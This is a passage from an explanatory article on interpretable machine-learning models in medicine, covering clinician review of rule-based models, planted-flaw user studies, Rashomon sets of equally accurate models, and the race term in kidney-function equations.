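The Münster team cites a review of 42 studies that applied explainable AI to health records. Nine of them used inherently interpretable models, and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results. More recent reviews of other fields found similar results. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026), a scoping review, found inherently interpretable models in 21 of 371 studies, or about 6%. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (2025) found expert review in only three studies. *A scoping review of self-supervised representation learning for clinical decision making* (2025) found that medical experts helped interpret the results in ten papers, about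 a fifth of its total.

Validation with clinicians is lacking in kidney medicine too. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review from October 2026, found no study that had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians, though most of the methods it discusses are post hoc. Even when experts check a model or its explanations, few studies report how many terms or rules the experts rejected.

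*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024) used diary entries from 214 cancer patients to learn rules that warn of an unplanned hospital visit. One rule raises a warning if a patient takes the drug cyclophosphamide, has a marked loss of appetite, and rates their own wellbeing below 47 out of 100. Two experienced oncologists, both members of the research team, read seven rules. They found six reasonable and useful, and suggested tightening several, for instance by adding a blood test for infection.

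The oncologists could tell that a rule made medical sense, but not how often it would be correct. When Trojan and colleagues trained a set of rules on 85% of the data and tested it on other patients, it caught 6 of 32 critical situations and raised 122 false alarms, so about one warning in twenty was right. An expert's own rules, written before the training, had caught no critical situations.

In a larger but less convincing review, Abkar, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026), in *Designing an explainable algorithm based on XGBoost and genetic algorithm*, asked ten clinicians to rate 80 rules about which Covid-19 patients need a hospital bed, and kept 40. The rules are a post hoc explanation of a black box. One approved rule predicts admission for patients over 62 who have a fever and a D-dimer level, a marker of blood clots, of at most 1.7. Another predicts *no* admission for patients over 65 with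 a fever, so a feverish 70-year-old with a D-dimer level of 1.7 or less fits both. Four more approved rules can't apply to anyone in the data. For example, one requires a D-dimer level of at least 4.2, although the highest recorded level is 3.9. The paper defines its approval score as the share of the ten raters who endorsed a rule, which can only be a multiple of 0.1, yet it reports scores such as 0.94. The count of 40 is hard to trust, and the panel's approval did not keep out rules that contradict each other.

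The shortest recent model, from Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, has five rules. In *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) used 12,172 admissions and 550 features to predict which patients will return to intensive or medium care within seven days. The rules have no order, so if several cover the same patient, the prediction is the readmission rate among all patients covered by any of them. The AUC was 0.705, compared with 0.752 for the best black box they tried.

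Yang and colleagues print a clinical interpretation beside each rule and do not report removing any rules. Three rules use measurements of illness, such as urea and breathing rate. The other two depend partly on how often staff ordered a test. Patients who had not come from heart or chest surgery and had at least six potassium measurements on their first day had a 13% risk of returning. Patients who had come from such surgery, had at least two platelet counts on their first day and left with fairly low urea had a 2% risk. The interpretations suggest that frequent testing reflects instability in the first group and routine monitoring in the second. Both readings are plausible, but a different testing schedule would change how the rules sort patients, even if the patients' health were the same.

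The researchers had no data on orders not to resuscitate or intubate. They point out that patients with such orders will not return to intensive care, which may have biased the model. No reader could detect this problem from the five rules. The model is not yet in use, according to Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready*, and Yang and colleagues say they still need to test it with clinicians.

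| Inspection | Readers | What they read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Münster, 2022 | Two senior physicians and the developer | 85 terms | 33 flagged, 18 removed |
| Gennatas and colleagues | 15 clinicians, who did not see the death rates | 126 rules | 12 largest disagreements examined, two problems found in the data |
| Trojan and colleagues | Two oncologists | 7 rules | 1 rejected, changes suggested to others |
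| Abkar and colleagues | Ten clinicians | 80 rules explaining a black box | 40 kept |
| Yang and colleagues | The researchers themselves | 5 rules | No removals reported |

The rejection rates in this table are not comparable. The Münster readers could remove a term for being obscure, the oncologists judged whether a rule was reasonable, and Abkar and colleagues aimed for ten rules in each of four groups. No one knew in advance which terms or rules were flawed, so the table doesn't show what share of the flaws readers missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant known flaws in a model.

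## Can readers find flaws that were planted on purpose?

Researchers plant a flaw by corrupting the training data so that the model learns a false pattern. They then give the model to people who don't know about the change and count how many notice. This produces a detection rate, which researchers cannot get from an inspection of a real model, like the one in Münster.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested data scientists in this way in *Interpreting Interpretability*. Two of the researchers, Caruana and Nori, had helped develop EBMs and had no obvious reason to make them look bad. The team interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work, then built six such problems into a study that used a public dataset from the 1994 US census. The model in the study predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from features such as age, education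 and occupation.

Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model. Six had an additive model, and the other five had a black box and SHAP, a post hoc method that splits each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The two models were about equally accurate. Everyone received a printed tutorial and answered ten questions, six of which were about the built-in problems. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if the answer expressed any confusion or suspicion, or called for more testing.

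| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave government workers three labels: "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, once in words and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
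| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four blocks, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The participants noticed 2.5 problems each on average, which overstates how well they could find flaws. No one could see the last two problems in the table by reading a curve, and the question about the 1994 data almost gives away its answer. For the other four, the participants noticed 11 of a possible 44, or a quarter, even though a question had pointed them to the right feature each time. A reader without such questions would probably find fewer. This fraction is a rough estimate because there were only eleven participants, and it combines the users of both tools, so it isn't a detection rate for additive models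 alone.

The false spike at age 38 is the same kind of flaw as the spike at the average P/F ratio in the intensive-care data. One user of the additive model saw that 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test used the same corrupted data, so its agreement was not evidence that the spike was real. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

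### Doubts that didn't change the decision

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. The survey used the same data and models, but participants saw images of the graphs and couldn't explore the data themselves. About half saw scrambled displays, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

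In this comparison, users of additive models answered more questions about the graphs correctly than users of SHAP, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. The scrambled displays made people less confident that the model was reasonable, and among those who saw them, users of additive models were more sceptical than users of SHAP. This is direct evidence that a readable model can help people sense that something is wrong.

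However, few participants expressed suspicion in their written answers, and those who saw nonsensical displays were about as willing to deploy the model as the other participants. Overall, about two thirds favoured deployment, 14% were neutral and 18% gave the model a low rating. Many relied on their general experience or made up a story that fitted the graphs. One SHAP user thought the model correctly associated being widowed with a higher income, because widowed people are more likely to inherit.

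Many participants also misunderstood the graphs. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the score on the vertical axis of an additive model's curve or SHAP's equivalent graph, and 48% didn't understand it at all. Participants often mistook the score for the model's prediction. Those with more machine-learning experience read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. That suggests training might help, although experienced people may differ from beginners in other ways.

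### Do ready-made graphs discourage thinking?

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, to find out why people use such tools so uncritically. They suspected *bounded rationality*, meaning that people have limited time and attention, so they stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. A clear graph might give them such an answer too early.

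The researchers gave 119 machine-learning practitioners the census data with two of the earlier flaws, the false ages and the repeated education feature. One group had an ordinary black box and had to write code for most of the explanations. Two groups received finished graphs, from an additive model or from SHAP. The last two used interactive tools that also let them compare groups of people or change someone's features and see how the prediction changed. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income.

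| Setup | Participants | Correct answers | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| Graphs from an additive model | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| Graphs from SHAP | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Interactive tool, additive model | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Interactive tool, SHAP | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 |

These scores are worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would give 40%. The people with explanations weren't guessing, though. Those who had the additive model's graphs gave 55 plausible but wrong answers out of 120, compared with 44 out of 125 in the group without ready-made explanations. Many of these answers were the ones that seemed most obvious from a quick look at the graph.

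The interactive tools took more effort to use than the plain graphs and didn't improve accuracy. Experience made people slightly less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong answer, but they still settled for plausible wrong answers.

The higher scores of the group without ready-made explanations don't show that people understand a model better when they can't see inside it. That group could still obtain explanations, and for at least one question its optional hint contained the graph that the others saw from the start. Its members also used a different model, read more of the documentation and wrote more code. Any of this could account for their scores. The experiment does suggest that people look less carefully when they are given finished graphs. It measured accuracy as the score on the five questions, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the two planted flaws. People who rated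 errors in the data as more likely tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest, at 0.30.

### Judging how much a term matters

A reader who spots an odd term also needs to know how much harm it could do, which is hard to tell from log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a feature has a weight of 1.61, so one extra unit multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by five. That unit raises Alice's risk from 10% to about 36% and Bob's from 25% to about 63%. If the cutoff for "high risk" is 50%, only Bob crosses it, and neither could easily tell from the weight whether they would.

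To test this, Dervovic and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each participant saw the weights of models with two features, an example input and the resulting probability. The researchers then changed one feature and asked whether the output would rise or fall, and by how much, with 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know" as the options for the amount. Participants mostly got the direction right. For the size of the change in a logistic model, their most common answer was "don't know", and the second most common was a wrong number.

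The same people did much better with a linearised version of each model. It replaces the logistic function with a straight line:

p = 1/2 + s/5.2, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

Here s is the model's sum of terms, as before. A weight of 1.61 now adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, unless the total reaches 0 or 1. The success rate for judging the size of a change was 23 to 50 percentage points higher than with the logistic models (95% confidence interval). For judging the direction, it was only 3 to 16 points higher.

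The researchers did not tell participants which models were logistic, so those who knew the formula had no cue to use it. They might have done better with that information and a calculator. Still, the result fits the history of the asthma rule, which people recognised by its sign. Judging whether a term with the right sign is too weak or too strong takes the skill these participants lacked.

Linearising a model is not always a good solution. In tests on public credit and bankruptcy data, it lowered the AUC by at most about 0.003, but it turns every predicted risk below about 7% into 0 and every one above about 93% into 1. A linearised pneumonia model could not separate a patient with a 1% risk of death from one with a 6% risk, and hospitals need such distinctions to decide whom to treat at home.

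### Does seeing the model help people correct it?

People who use a model usually see one prediction at a time and can overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how the model works helps such users. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople from an online marketplace for small jobs estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the weight of each feature, while others saw only the predicted price.

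The first three experiments used one model with two features and another with eight. The researchers adjusted the models to predict the same prices for almost all the apartments, so that any difference in behaviour would come from what people saw. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment.

In the first experiment, participants had to guess the model's prediction before they saw it. Showing the weights helped when the model had two of them, with guesses off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 when the weights were hidden. It didn't help when the model had eight, where the average error was $261,000 with the weights visible and $239,000 with them hidden. On ordinary apartments, people did not follow the simple visible model more closely than the other versions, although copying its predictions would have improved their estimates.

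The researchers also included an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment, so its prediction was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

This effect did not appear in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference. In the earlier experiments, people who saw the weights might have guessed the model's inflated price more accurately and then stuck too close to their guess, or the extra numbers might have distracted them from the strange apartment.

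The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and added a warning for some participants that the apartment might be an outlier. The average estimates were as follows:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Without a warning, seeing the weights raised the average estimate by about $110,000, or 8%. This happened even though nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so distraction is the more likely explanation, although the researchers didn't track what people were looking at. The warning removed the difference, lowered both groups' estimates, and helped people more than hiding the weights did.

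These experiments test whether people can spot a bad prediction, not whether they can spot a bad rule. Participants could see the weight of $350,000 per bathroom, but nobody asked them whether it made sense for a tiny apartment. The researchers saw from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and used this to design the unusual apartments. This is a small success for inspection, though by experts who were looking for a weakness. A doctor treating a patient is in much the same position as the participants, and may miss a bad rule that an auditor would notice.

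### Would domain experts do better?

The participants in the planted-flaw studies were data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners, and the eleven people in the 2020 study were mostly unfamiliar with the census data. Doctors reading a medical model might do better, because they have firmer expectations about what each curve should look like. But they might be worse at recognising signs of missing values or duplicate categories, which are data problems rather than medical ones. The Münster test with twelve doctors was similar to a planted-flaw experiment, but the model had learned the suspicious terms itself, and the only basis for calling them wrong was the research team's opinion.

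More recent work also leaves much of this open. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) discusses three earlier studies that deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. All three measured the combined accuracy of people and AI, so the results could reflect changes in trust rather than understanding. People could also catch mistakes in these tasks by eye or with everyday logic, which they often can't do with a table of laboratory values. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Laypeople made more corrections to an inaccurate model than to an accurate one, but they were adjusting individual predictions.

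### What might help readers

Warnings about unusual cases have the best evidence, because the apartment experiment compared people who received one with people who did not. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to identify such cases, but they did not test this. Doctors would probably learn to ignore the warnings if every third patient triggered a false alarm. For curves, the spike-finding program by Chen and colleagues might well have caught the spike at age 38, but they did not show that readers make better decisions when they receive its flags.

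Readers could also write down what they expect before they see a curve. The third apartment experiment suggests that this may help, but all its participants gave their own prices first, so it had no comparison group. Gennatas and colleagues also had no comparison group when they hid the death rates from their clinicians. In a small trial before the third apartment experiment, people alternated between pricing an apartment and seeing the simple visible model, and their own first estimates moved towards its predictions. The researchers therefore asked for all the first estimates before showing the model. A team that inspects an additive model could likewise sketch every curve it expects before opening the first graph.

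A guided check would give readers specific questions to answer about each term. Vague questions seem to work poorly. When people in the 2020 study were asked about the relationship between age and income, only four of eleven questioned the spike. A useful check probably has to name the possible flaw, for example by asking whether the curve jumps at the feature's average value or whether two categories mean the same thing. The question about using 1994 data today came close to naming the flaw, and ten of eleven people saw the problem, though that question was also easier. The Münster readers had a list of four kinds of problem to look for, but no second team worked without a list. None of these studies tested whether such a list helps people find more planted flaws.

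Simpler graphs might also help. Hegselmann and colleagues found that doctors' ability to interpret a graph depended on its complexity. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) proposes measuring this complexity by properties such as a curve's length, and compares these measurements with users' reported mental effort. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in EBMs are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and restricts each one to a single smooth hump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms. Smoother heat maps should be easier to read, but a smooth hump can also be wrong, and the restriction could hide a sudden spike that would have revealed a flaw.

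## Do equally accurate interpretable models show the same flaws?

Readers in the earlier studies mostly judged one model at a time. But several models can usually predict about equally well on the same dataset, and their curves may differ depending on the training program. A reader who finds a flaw in one model might therefore have found none in another.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) used ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and law to compare nine ways of training an additive model without pair terms. Four methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866: the EBM, XGBoost (another boosted-tree program), splines (smooth curves) and FLAM (which favours flat steps). A more complex XGBoost model that could combine features also scored 0.866.

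The models' curves often differed. One dataset, which researchers use to study the COMPAS tool, contains records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County. In the spline model trained on this dataset, the predicted risk of reoffending rises steeply with length of stay, while FLAM's curve for that feature is flat. The two models' AUCs differ by 0.001.

### A racial effect that comes and goes

Two models trained on the same defendants' records gave conflicting results on race. An ordinary EBM takes the features in turn, so even a weak feature can account for part of the outcome. Chang and colleagues also built a "best-first" version, in which each new tree uses whichever feature reduces the error most. This makes the model sparse, meaning it relies mainly on a few strong features. The ordinary EBM shows a clear effect of race and the sparse one almost none, though their AUCs are nearly equal,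 at 0.743 and 0.745 respectively.

A model with a flat race curve can still treat racial groups differently. If other features are correlated with race, the sparse model can express the same pattern through them, and a reader who checks the race curve for bias would find none. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend the denser model for finding bias, though they concede there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes.

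They also measured how the loss changed for each group. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions that grows with the model's confidence. The table compares two sparser models with the ordinary EBM.

| Group | Defendants | Best-first EBM | EBM without the race feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other | 343 | +1.5% | +0.3% |
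| Asian | 31 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.3% | +1.4% |

The increase of about 6% for Asian defendants is based on 31 people. If the losses were measured on the usual held-out 15% of the data, each test included only about five of these defendants. Results from such small samples are unstable. For example, the loss for Native Americans fell by 5.3% when the researchers removed the feature for *sex*.

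The 1994 census data offer somewhat better evidence. Removing race raised the loss by 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. An overall accuracy score would not reveal this increase, because a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on the average.

### What smooth curves leave out

The training method also determines which data errors a reader can see. In the intensive-care data, the EBM and FLAM both show a sudden drop in risk at the average P/F ratio, which comes from filled-in missing values. The splines can't bend sharply enough to show this drop. Their curve is distorted between about 300 and 600 instead, and Chang and colleagues conclude that it underestimates the risk of patients in this range. The flaw therefore affects more patients in the splines than in the other two models, and it doesn't look like a mistake.

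Tree-based curves have the opposite weakness. Chang and colleagues kept real patients' features but generated artificial outcomes from a model whose curves they knew. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based programs drew a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A jump in an EBM curve is therefore weaker evidence of a treatment threshold than it seems, although the 2020 neural additive model also showed dips at these values.

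The researchers also used these artificial datasets to score how well each method recovered the true curves, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. They took each method's lowest score across five kinds of true model and averaged these lowest scores over six datasets. FLAM scored 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. Chang and colleagues still rank the EBM first overall, narrowly ahead of XGBoost, because they also count accuracy, the use of many features and the detection of anomalies. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop EBMs. The results support training several kinds of model and comparing their curves more than trusting any one kind.

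### Two features with the same information

Different curves can make identical predictions when features overlap. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data. The three formulas below then fit the data equally well.

| Formula | Apparent role of x₂ | Prediction when x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Prediction when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | None | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Raises risk | 2 | 1 |
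| 3x₁ − x₂ | Lowers risk | 2 | 3 |

The last formula makes x₂ look protective, although the other two formulas fit the data equally well. A doctor might take the x₂ term for another asthma rule and delete it, which would leave 3x₁ and raise the prediction for a patient with both features from 2 to 3. The formulas also give different predictions for a patient whose two features differ, and no test on the original data can show which prediction is right.

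Real features are seldom identical, but many are strongly correlated, and curves can cancel each other out in the same way. Statisticians call this *concurvity*. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, reduce it by adding a penalty during training:

total = prediction loss + λ × average of |corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of terms

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, the two terms of x₁ + x₂ have a correlation of 1, and those of 3x₁ − x₂ have a correlation of −1, so both formulas receive the full penalty. The formula 2x₁ has only one active term, so it receives no penalty.

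However, 2x₂ avoids it too. When Siems and colleagues trained models on two identical features, the penalised models used one or the other, with neither consistently favoured. When the correlation was 0.9 and only x₁ affected the outcome, they used x₁ more often.

The researchers trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without it to predict Californian house prices. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both curves showed only small effects, and the importance of each feature varied less between runs. The penalty raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

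The penalty makes curves easier to read, but it could also hide a bias. If race and neighbourhood carried the same information, a penalised model might assign the whole effect to neighbourhood and leave the race curve flat. Siems and colleagues defer the question of how the penalty affects fairness to future work. They also note that, unlike the sparse methods, it doesn't directly limit the number of features.

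### Moving an effect between curves and heat maps

Pair terms create a second ambiguity, even when the features are unrelated. Take two independent yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 for half of the patients, and a risk that rises by 1 only if both are present. One way to draw this is a single heat map of x₁x₂, with no effect for either feature alone. Another uses two curves and a weaker interaction:

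x₁x₂ = 1/4 + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The two versions give the same output for every patient, but a reader of the first would say that neither feature matters by itself, while a reader of the second would say that each one raises the risk. Centring the terms doesn't settle which reading is right, because subtracting 1/4 from the first version's heat map makes it average zero without changing its shape.

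Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, settle it with a convention: a heat map may contain only what single-feature curves can't express. Every row and column of the map must therefore average zero. Their program enforces this by moving averages out of the map:

1. The original map has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), one row for each value of x₁. The row averages are 0 and ½. The program subtracts them and adds them to the curve for x₁, which leaves the rows (0, 0) and (−½, ½).
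2. The column averages are now −¼ and ¼. The program moves these to the curve for x₂, which leaves (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼).
3. The curve for x₁ still averages ¼, so the program moves this amount to the baseline.

The result is the second version above, which makes the same predictions. Each of its three terms accounts for a third of the variance in the predictions, whereas the original heat map accounted for all of it.

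In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. This came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed it. EBM-style training fits the single-feature curves first, so purification usually has less to move into them. But it noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen in an intensive-care model, because that feature was in many pair terms.

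The purified curves depend on which patients the program averages over. In the example with two yes-or-no features, the curve for x₁ shows a risk increase of 0.5 because half the patients have x₂. For the same model, the increase would be 0.9 if 90% of patients had x₂ and 0.1 if 10% did. Two hospitals could therefore purify the same model on their own patients and get different graphs. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of distribution also changed the strength of the effects in a model that imitates COMPAS, and they conclude that anyone interpreting such effects must first specify the distribution.

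Purification doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) gives the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If the two features are nearly equal, x₁x₂ is nearly x₁², which a single curve can represent, so we can't tell from the data whether an interaction exists. Enouen and Liu (2025) explain in *INSTASHAP* that the tidy division of variance also fails when features are correlated.

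### Listing the good models

The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four people give different accounts of a murder. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* quotes his concern that two statisticians (in that 2025 paper's account) could fit different models to the same data and draw different conclusions about nature. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss L is close to the lowest one found:

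R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that the tolerance ε typically corresponds to a 1–3% drop in accuracy. They point out that developers already produce many models within this tolerance when they try different settings, features and random starting points, even if they keep only one.

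For small decision trees, a program can list the whole set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the program TreeFARMS and a companion tool that displays the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a newer method for trees, and *Falling Trees* (2026) cites methods for rule lists and rule sets.

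Additive models need a different approach because their curves can vary continuously. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) divide each feature into fixed bins, so a model is a list of numbers, one per bin. The loss forms a bowl over all possible lists, and the good models lie near the bottom. Their program approximates this region with an ellipsoid, which it can search quickly for a model whose curves have a particular shape.

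Comparing equally accurate models can show which patterns a model needs to fit the data well. In a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was the most important feature in every good model. The jump in the blood-pressure curve at about 60 was less clearly needed. A user who asked for a steadily falling curve could get one in 0.04 seconds, but when users asked for specific curves with no jump, the closest good models still had a small one.

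Zhong and colleagues applied the same method to the P/F ratio. Of the 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 had a sudden drop in risk at about 330, while some of the others had a sudden rise. The bin there contained only about one patient in 8,000, so its value hardly affected the loss. This can't be the bin with the filled-in averages, which would hold most of the patients. Either the researchers prepared the data differently or the drop they examined lies beside the imputed value. The result doesn't undermine the missing-value explanation, but it shows that accuracy barely constrains a curve where there are few patients, including those with rare diseases or from small minorities.

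### Choosing a model without the flaw

Rudin and colleagues see the choice among equally accurate models as an advantage. They write that "understandable models have understandable flaws", and that users are rarely satisfied with the first model because they notice things to fix. Normally the developer has to add a constraint and retrain after each complaint. With the whole set available, the user can pick an equally accurate model that lacks the flaw. A program can also search the set for models that meet a stated requirement, such as a predicted risk that never falls with age or similar error rates for two groups.

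Hsu and colleagues extend the idea to models already in use. If an audit finds inputs that one model handles badly, an institution can switch to another good model without retraining.

This is a good answer when someone has noticed the flaw and the data also support an equally accurate model without it. But the experiments with planted flaws showed that flaws are difficult to notice, and a longer list of models gives a reader more to inspect. Rudin and colleagues say that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if a tool organises them well, but they illustrate this with screenshots and don't test whether readers can do it.

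Confounding by treatment is a harder case because every model in the set has to fit the same hospital deaths. A model that adds risk for asthma, as triage requires, may therefore fall outside the set, and a user who insists on near-optimal accuracy would then reject it.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, conclude that developers have to search deliberately for fairer models among the equally accurate ones. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) cautions that the promised benefits of having many equally accurate models, including less discriminatory options, may not appear in practice.

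### Choosing a model that hides it

A developer can use the same freedom to make a model look better than it is. For example, a company that wanted to avoid questions about race could publish the sparse version of the two EBMs trained on the COMPAS data, truthfully report that it was as accurate as the other, and invite anyone to read its curves. Another company might publish the sparse version with no intent to mislead, because many people prefer models with fewer features.

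Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, warn that parties with a stake in the outcome can select a self-serving model from many equally accurate ones. Their proposed remedies include registering the analysis plan in advance and reporting how the results change under other reasonable choices. Averaging many good models would leave less room for selection, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that the same problem may arise again with the averages, since many different ones may fit the data well.

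An outside auditor with the training data could compute the Rashomon set and check whether the developer passed over a fairer model. Rudin and colleagues count this among the main policy uses of their methods. For model types without an efficient way to list the set, the auditor would have to train many models, which *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes as a significant barrier. Publishing the set would let everyone check it, but Hsu and colleagues show that each additional model reveals more about the people in the training data, which matters if they are patients.

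An easier check is to compare the model's predictions and errors across racial groups before looking at the curves. These figures don't depend on how the model divides an effect among its terms, so they still reflect the effect of race even if it has been moved to a correlated feature.

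## Why did disputed rules stay in formulas that anyone could read?

Doctors used some disputed rules for years although the formulas that contained them were in print. Even a rule that anyone can read stays in a formula until someone recognises it as flawed and someone with authority over the formula changes it.

### The race term in kidney tests

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR requires injecting a tracer and timing how fast the tracer leaves the body, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from the level of creatinine in the blood. Doctors use the estimate (eGFR) to diagnose kidney disease, choose drug doses and decide when a patient can join the waiting list for a transplant.

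From 1999, the standard US equations multiplied the estimate by a fixed number if the patient was Black. Levey and colleagues derived the first of them from 1,628 patients with kidney disease, and their factor was 1.18. A shorter version raised it to 1.21. The equation that replaced these in 2009, CKD-EPI, used more people, with 8,254 for development and 3,896 for validation according to *Kidney function estimation equations*. It is:

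eGFR = 141 × min(c/κ, 1)^α × max(c/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here c is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is an additive model. Its race term adds about 0.15 to that sum for every Black patient.

Take a man of 55 with a creatinine level of 3.6, which is four times κ:

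141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.993^55 ≈ 17.9

If he is Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.8. US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR is 20 or less. So if two men had the same age and blood test result, only the man who isn't Black could start to accumulate waiting time.

In the data used to develop the equations, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. Including race made the equations fit better, so an accuracy test would have favoured keeping the race term.

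Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones collected the objections in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), a survey of medical formulas that adjust for race. They argued that the evidence about muscle was weak and that the adjustment could delay referral to a specialist or a transplant for Black patients, who already have higher rates of kidney failure. They suggested that doctors ask whether a race adjustment has robust evidence and a plausible causal mechanism behind it, and whether it would reduce or worsen inequality. Doctors can't answer these questions by looking at the number 1.159 in the formula.

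Others objected to the racial category itself. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes concerns that clinics recorded race inconsistently and that the equation had no good way to handle patients who identify as multiracial.

Defenders of the race term also had a serious argument. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that deleting the term without adjusting the other coefficients makes the equation underestimate kidney function in Black adults more severely. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or give too small a dose.

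### What changed when the race term went

Several US organisations began to reconsider the race term in 2019. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. Over ten months it compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard testimony from patients, doctors and trainees. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's six criteria, which included accuracy and the consequences for care. In 2021 the task force told all US laboratories to adopt a new version of CKD-EPI that researchers had refitted without race.

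The recommendation relied mainly on a study by Inker and colleagues (2021), who compared the equations with measured GFR. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
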